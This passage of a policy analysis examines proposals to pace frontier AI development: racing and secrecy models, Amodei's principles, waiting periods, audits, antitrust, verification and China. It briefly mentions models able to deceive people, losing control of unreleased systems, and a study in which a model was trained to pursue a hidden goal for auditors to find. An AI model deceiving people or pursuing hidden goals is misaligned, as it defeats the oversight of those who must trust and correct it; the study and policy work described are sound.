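Firms already above the threshold can pause to let safety catch up, but they would wait at most about 20 months at a risk of 7% and almost four years at 12%. If safety needs longer than that to catch up, they earn more by continuing to race. Rivals that delay cooperation too long may therefore lose their reason to cooperate.

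Faster safety research makes pacing easier because the firms give up less growth. If safety advanced at 80% of full speed instead of 50%, the boundaries would fall to 2% and 4%. But even very fast safety research doesn't guarantee cooperation, since both firms may still race if each expects the other to.

### How secrecy undermines restraint

Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that see a rival's progress only when the rival deploys a new model. A firm can then race in secret, build up a lead and keep the extra profit after its rival finds out. The longer the rival takes to find out, the more tempting this becomes.

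In the example, pacing can survive a delay of almost five years when the yearly risk is 7%, about a year when it is 5.5%, and only five months when it is 5.2%. When the risk is above 10%, pacing can survive any delay. Secrecy therefore threatens pacing most when the risk is barely high enough to make the firms hold back.

The model probably understates the problem for AI labs. It treats a hidden AI system as harmless and useless until its owner deploys it, but Anthropic's staff use unreleased systems to speed up their research, and a lab could lose control of a system that its rivals had never seen. The model also includes only two firms, and safety research in it advances at the same rate whatever they do.

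Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working in each lab could reveal hidden progress sooner. Several proposals now before governments and the industry include such evaluators.

### What the main proposals would do

| Proposal | What it limits | Whom it binds | Who checks | Cost to innovation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employees' statement, July 2026 | Nothing yet | Nobody | Nobody | None yet |
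| Amodei's plan, September 2026 | The pace of capability gains | Labs in democracies, and later perhaps China's | Evaluators inside each lab | Depends on a limit he has not set |
| Amodei's five principles, November 2026 | Unsafe training and use, and how soon a new model can help build the next | Companies at or near the frontier, by law | Government, approved auditors and embedded evaluators | Larger as AI does more of the research |
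| Hassabis's standards body | The release of models, if its reviews become compulsory | Volunteers at first | A body that the industry pays for and the federal government oversees | Delays before release |
| White House Accord, September 2026 | No limit on speed | Six companies, voluntarily | Outside auditors and board committees | Staff time and fees |
| State audit laws | Poor safety procedures | The developers each law covers | Outside auditors | Staff time and fees |

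The employees' statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, calls for help developing the tools that a slowdown would need, but does not ask any company to slow down now. John Schulman, chief scientist of the start-up Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed partly because it "helps establish common knowledge" that the labs may need to coordinate. This could matter if firms would be willing to slow down once they trusted one another to do the same. Ilya Sutskever, who now runs his own AI company, warned that pacing works only if it is international and that doing it badly could make things worse.

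In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that a slowdown would have achieved little in 2023, because models were too weak to show how a dangerous one might behave. Today's models can deceive people and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers could learn a great deal by studying them. He thinks even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

His plan has three steps. First, each lab would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, much as some bank supervisors work alongside a bank's staff. Labs in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* describes four levels of agreement with China, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause.

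On 30 November he turned this into an outline for legislation. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, sets out five principles:

1. Developers would assess the risks of a model before they began training it or used it internally, as well as before releasing it, and would publish serious incidents.
2. A government agency or approved third party would test models and audit developers. Officials could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk.
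3. Developers would have to admit embedded evaluators.
4. A developer would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build its successor. Officials could extend the wait.
5. Officials could stop the training or use of a model whose safety and security fell short of the standard for its level of capability.

Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) gives these details and reports Anthropic's voluntary steps. The company has postponed pre-training its next model from November to January, and will wait longer if its security and alignment are not ready. It has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and is moving more than 100 others. It is also testing a shorter, 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to help improve the next one.

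### What a waiting period would cost

Researchers could keep using the previous model during the wait, so the rule would not stop their work. Suppose a lab needs 12 months to develop its next model with its current tools, and a new model makes its research 50% faster. The work would take eight months if the lab could use the new model at once, and nine if it had to wait three months first. A three-month wait would therefore delay the next model by one month, and a 14-day wait would delay it by about five days.

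A waiting period slows research more as automation improves. If the new model made research ten times as fast, the work would take just over a month without the rule and almost four with it. As Amodei wants, the rule would therefore slow research only slightly when AI gives researchers modest help, and much more when progress threatens to accelerate out of control.

But even in the second case, the lab finishes in four months instead of the original 12. This supports a complaint by Andrew Yoon of the safety non-profit CivAI. He says in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) that the proposal would not stop AI progress from "dramatically accelerating from where it is today".

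The rule would also be easy to interpret loosely. Anthropic lets staff use a new model for safety and security research during its 14-day wait if the company thinks the model is safe to use. A lab could use the new model to make the next one follow instructions more reliably and call that safety work, even though it would also improve the product.

Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project object to approving models one at a time. They argue that nobody can reliably tell how dangerous a model might become, so official approval could reassure the public without protecting it. This is a good reason not to rely on tests alone. A fixed waiting period wouldn't require officials to predict a model's dangers, but they would still have to decide which models it covered.

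### Standards bodies, audits and bans

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, wants a body like FINRA, through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves under federal supervision. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that his version would begin with voluntary reviews before release, which could later become a condition of selling a model. It reports that Amodei, by contrast, prefers a federal agency that could block releases from the start, whereas Sam Altman prefers an American-led international forum that certifies countries and companies.

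An industry-funded body could probably hire experts faster than a government agency and pay them better. But the labs would be funding the body that oversees them. Reviews before release would also miss much of the danger from models that a lab uses only internally.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence covers more of what happens inside a company. The Associated Press reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Amodei says it also recommends steps similar to his embedded evaluators. No court can enforce the accord, and it does not change the reward for arriving first, which may be why Li Gan found that it would not slow the race in the model.

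State laws such as Illinois's SB 315 make outside audits mandatory rather than voluntary. An auditor can check whether a lab follows its own safety policy, but a lab with a weak policy could still pass. Penalties also have to be large enough to deter violations. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish safety policies and report serious incidents, but its maximum fine is $1m per violation, an amount Anthropic took in every 15 minutes in the first half of 2026.

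Auditors may also be reluctant to upset a large client. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* reports that Anthropic is paying the consultancy Accenture $1bn over five years to evaluate it. Accenture could survive without the contract, but the managers responsible would probably not want to lose it. A government could reduce this problem by choosing the auditor itself and charging the lab a fee.

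Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to go much further. In September they introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would outlaw AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause advanced development until the federal government had written comprehensive rules. Of all these proposals, it would do the most to end the race, but it would also prevent the most innovation. Legislators would have to define superintelligence precisely enough for developers to know when to stop.

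### Rewarding safety work

Governments and donors can also speed up safety research, which in Fudenberg and Koh's model reduces what firms lose by pacing themselves. These funders could start with prizes for finding faults, because competing to find faults has few of the drawbacks of competing to build the most capable model.

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran a contest from 2023 to 2025 for AI systems that find and fix security flaws in software. In the final, seven teams' systems found 54 of the 70 flaws the organisers had planted, and fixed 43. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. The winning team received $4m, and DARPA asked the finalists to release their systems for anyone to use.

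This worked because the organisers could count the flaws. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, ran a contest in 2022 with results that were harder to measure. The center asked for ways to make an AI system report the information it has, even when a false answer would look better. It received 197 proposals and paid $274,000 for promising ideas, but nobody solved the problem.

Prize organisers can sometimes make a vague problem measurable by planting an answer for entrants to find. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded. The fourth, which could question the model but had no access to its weights or training data, failed. A prize could use the same design, with a new hidden goal for each round. However, it would reward skill at finding planted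 goals, which may be easier to detect than goals a model develops by accident.

Outside researchers need chips too. Britain's public supercomputer Isambard-AI has 5,448 advanced Nvidia chips, which provide about half a percent of the computing power Anthropic used at the end of 2025. That is far too little to train a frontier model, but enough for many experiments on open-weight models. Public compute would do more for safety if the labs also gave approved researchers access to their closed models.

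Labs can also share what they find. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models with some of the usual safeguards switched off and published the results. Such exchanges take few resources and give each lab a critic with a reason to look hard for flaws.

Some safety research also makes AI more capable. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind developed a way to train AI on people's judgements, partly to make systems do what people intended. OpenAI later used a version of it to make ChatGPT, which set off the commercial race. Funders who don't want safety research to make AI more capable could favour work that mainly helps people detect danger, such as searching AI systems for hidden goals.

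None of these measures removes the reward for arriving first, and in Gan's model, labs give up part of any safety gain to go faster. The measures are still worthwhile because they would help whether or not the labs ever agreed to slow down.

### Would limits protect the leading labs?

The American Conservative argues that pacing would create a cartel, because start-ups cannot afford to comply with rules that Anthropic can. The New Indian Express cites the economist George Stigler, who made the general argument in 1971 that industries usually capture their regulators and use them to keep competitors out. Anthropic has an obvious interest in slowing its rivals.

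Fortune (2026) quotes Amodei's reply that Anthropic tries hard to propose rules that disadvantage frontier companies. A government could test that claim by checking whom a rule covers. Axios found that Amodei, Hassabis and Altman all want to regulate only the small class of models that could cause a catastrophe. Under such a rule, a start-up that builds a chatbot for legal work on someone else's model would avoid most of the cost.

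A start-up that wants to reach the frontier would also have to pay for audits, but they would be a small part of its costs. Anthropic's contract with Accenture costs $200m a year. Its compute for research, training and internal use cost at least $5.93bn in the first half of 2026, a rate of almost $12bn a year. A newcomer that spent as much as Anthropic on both would pay less than 2% as much for audits as for this compute.

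Slow approvals could hurt a newcomer more than fees would, especially if it had borrowed money for chips that sat idle while it waited. A regulator could set deadlines for its decisions. Open-weight developers face a harder problem because they cannot withdraw a model after release. A strict rule might stop them from releasing their most capable models, and customers would lose the cheapest alternatives to the closed labs' models.

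If only the best models have to wait, limits on speed could even help weaker labs catch up and give customers more choice among top models. The greater danger is that labs that meet to agree on a pace also learn to compete less on price.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the political scientist Karpf (2026) accepts that commercial racing makes AI more dangerous but objects to letting the industry police itself. He points out that Amodei's company is winning the race it wants to slow. His objection is strong against a private agreement but much weaker against limits set by an independent regulator.

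### Can competitors legally agree to slow down?

American antitrust law generally forbids competitors to agree to produce less, and an agreement to develop technology more slowly could break the same rules, even if its purpose is safety. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had stopped its members from bidding against one another on price. The society said that competitive bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The court held that an industry cannot defend such a restriction by arguing that competition itself is harmful. Labs that defended a joint slowdown by saying that racing is dangerous would be making much the same argument.

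Regulators have challenged agreements about technology before. In 1969 the American government accused the big carmakers of conspiring to delay equipment that reduced pollution, and the companies settled. Unlike the carmakers' agreement, which made cars dirtier, a pause in AI might protect the public, but a lab's lawyers could not be sure a court would accept the distinction.

An article in Lawfare argues that legal uncertainty discourages labs from cooperating on safety, and that the problem is most acute for a coordinated pause. It quotes a leading developer as saying that it would expect to slow down or pause if the others near the frontier verifiably did so. Another Lawfare article suggests that the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission could publish guidance promising to weigh the benefits of good-faith safety research against any harm to competition, instead of treating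 it as automatically illegal. Congress could also exempt particular kinds of cooperation.

The antitrust risk depends on what the labs do. A lab can admit outside evaluators or delay its own model without making an agreement with a rival. Sharing safety test results is fairly safe if the labs leave out prices and product plans. A private agreement among labs to stop training for six months is much riskier. Companies can lawfully campaign together for legislation, and a law that limited all of them would make such an agreement unnecessary. A narrow antitrust exemption would still be useful in an emergency, when Congress might take too long to act.

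### Could anyone check a slowdown?

The New Indian Express compares an AI speed limit with nuclear arms control. In 1963 America, Britain and the Soviet Union banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground, where they could not reliably detect tests from a distance. Later treaties limited missiles, whose launchers satellites can count. But from outside, a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same as one where an AI is answering users' questions.

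Evaluators embedded in a lab could check when it began a large training run, which model its researchers were using and how many chips each project had. A company would find these things harder to disguise than its overall rate of progress. Arms control offers a precedent. Under a 1987 treaty, American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk and checked what left its gates, while Soviet inspectors did the same in Utah.

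Even inside a lab, evaluators would have to interpret what they saw, because the lab could split a large training run into several smaller projects or find a method that achieved the same result with fewer chips. Amodei admits that companies might get around limits on inputs such as computing power. To make this harder, a law could give evaluators the right to see any internal model or experiment, and could protect employees who report what a company has hidden.

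These methods suit American labs, which have to obey American courts. Neither America nor China is likely to let the other's inspectors read its training code, because a good inspector would learn valuable secrets. The two governments could more easily start by promising to share less sensitive information, such as reports of serious accidents.

### China would keep going

Amodei rejects a full pause partly because he does not want authoritarian governments to build powerful AI first. He wants America to slow down while restricting China's access to chips and protecting American models from theft and copying. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) says Amodei supports three bills on these controls. Mowshowitz agrees with him that America's lead leaves room for reasonable precautions.

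Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed American ones by seven months on average. If Chinese labs kept their pace, a six-week delay by all the American labs would use up about a fifth of that lead. The American labs would keep most of their lead after one such delay, but a delay every year would eliminate it in about five years. The lead might shrink by less than this, because Chinese labs learn from American models and would have less to copy if the frontier moved more slowly.

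Chip controls could provide more time but might also make cooperation harder. The New Indian Express describes a model by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute in which the laggard of two rivals may speed up when the leader pauses. In the model, the laggard changes its mind if it grows more afraid of a catastrophe, but not if its supply of chips is cut. The newspaper complains that Amodei's first essay gave three paragraphs to chips and one sentence to sharing evidence with Beijing about incidents. America would lose little by sharing that evidence, provided it did not explain how to repeat the attacks.

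Chinese state media reacted badly to the September essay. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, quotes the state-run Global Times calling the essay an attempt to "exclude China from the global AI governance system". That criticism is not a formal refusal to negotiate. China's government has proposed its own international AI organisation, and would presumably prefer rules that it helped to write. In September the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

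President Trump has been less willing to slow American companies. He called fear of AI a "hoax" after Amodei's first essay, and his treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that if China took the lead, "nothing else would matter". So the administration will probably accept audits and a hotline before it accepts a limit on the speed of AI development.

Congress may be more receptive. Democrats will control both houses from January 2027, and *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that the party's leaders support legislation. But Trump could veto a bill, and overriding the veto would take a two-thirds majority in each house. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) says Amodei's proposals have had a chilly reception outside Anthropic.

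Some people who like Amodei's principles doubt that Anthropic will fight for them. Amodei says a federal law should set a minimum and leave states free to be stricter in most areas. But Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI wrote on X that Anthropic had so far supported only one federal bill, which Common Dreams describes as a draft the industry produced in October. The bill would have overridden some state laws and made it harder for the government to block a dangerous model unless catastrophe was imminent. Bullock suggests that someone write the bill Amodei's essay describes, so that Anthropic has to say publicly whether it supports it.
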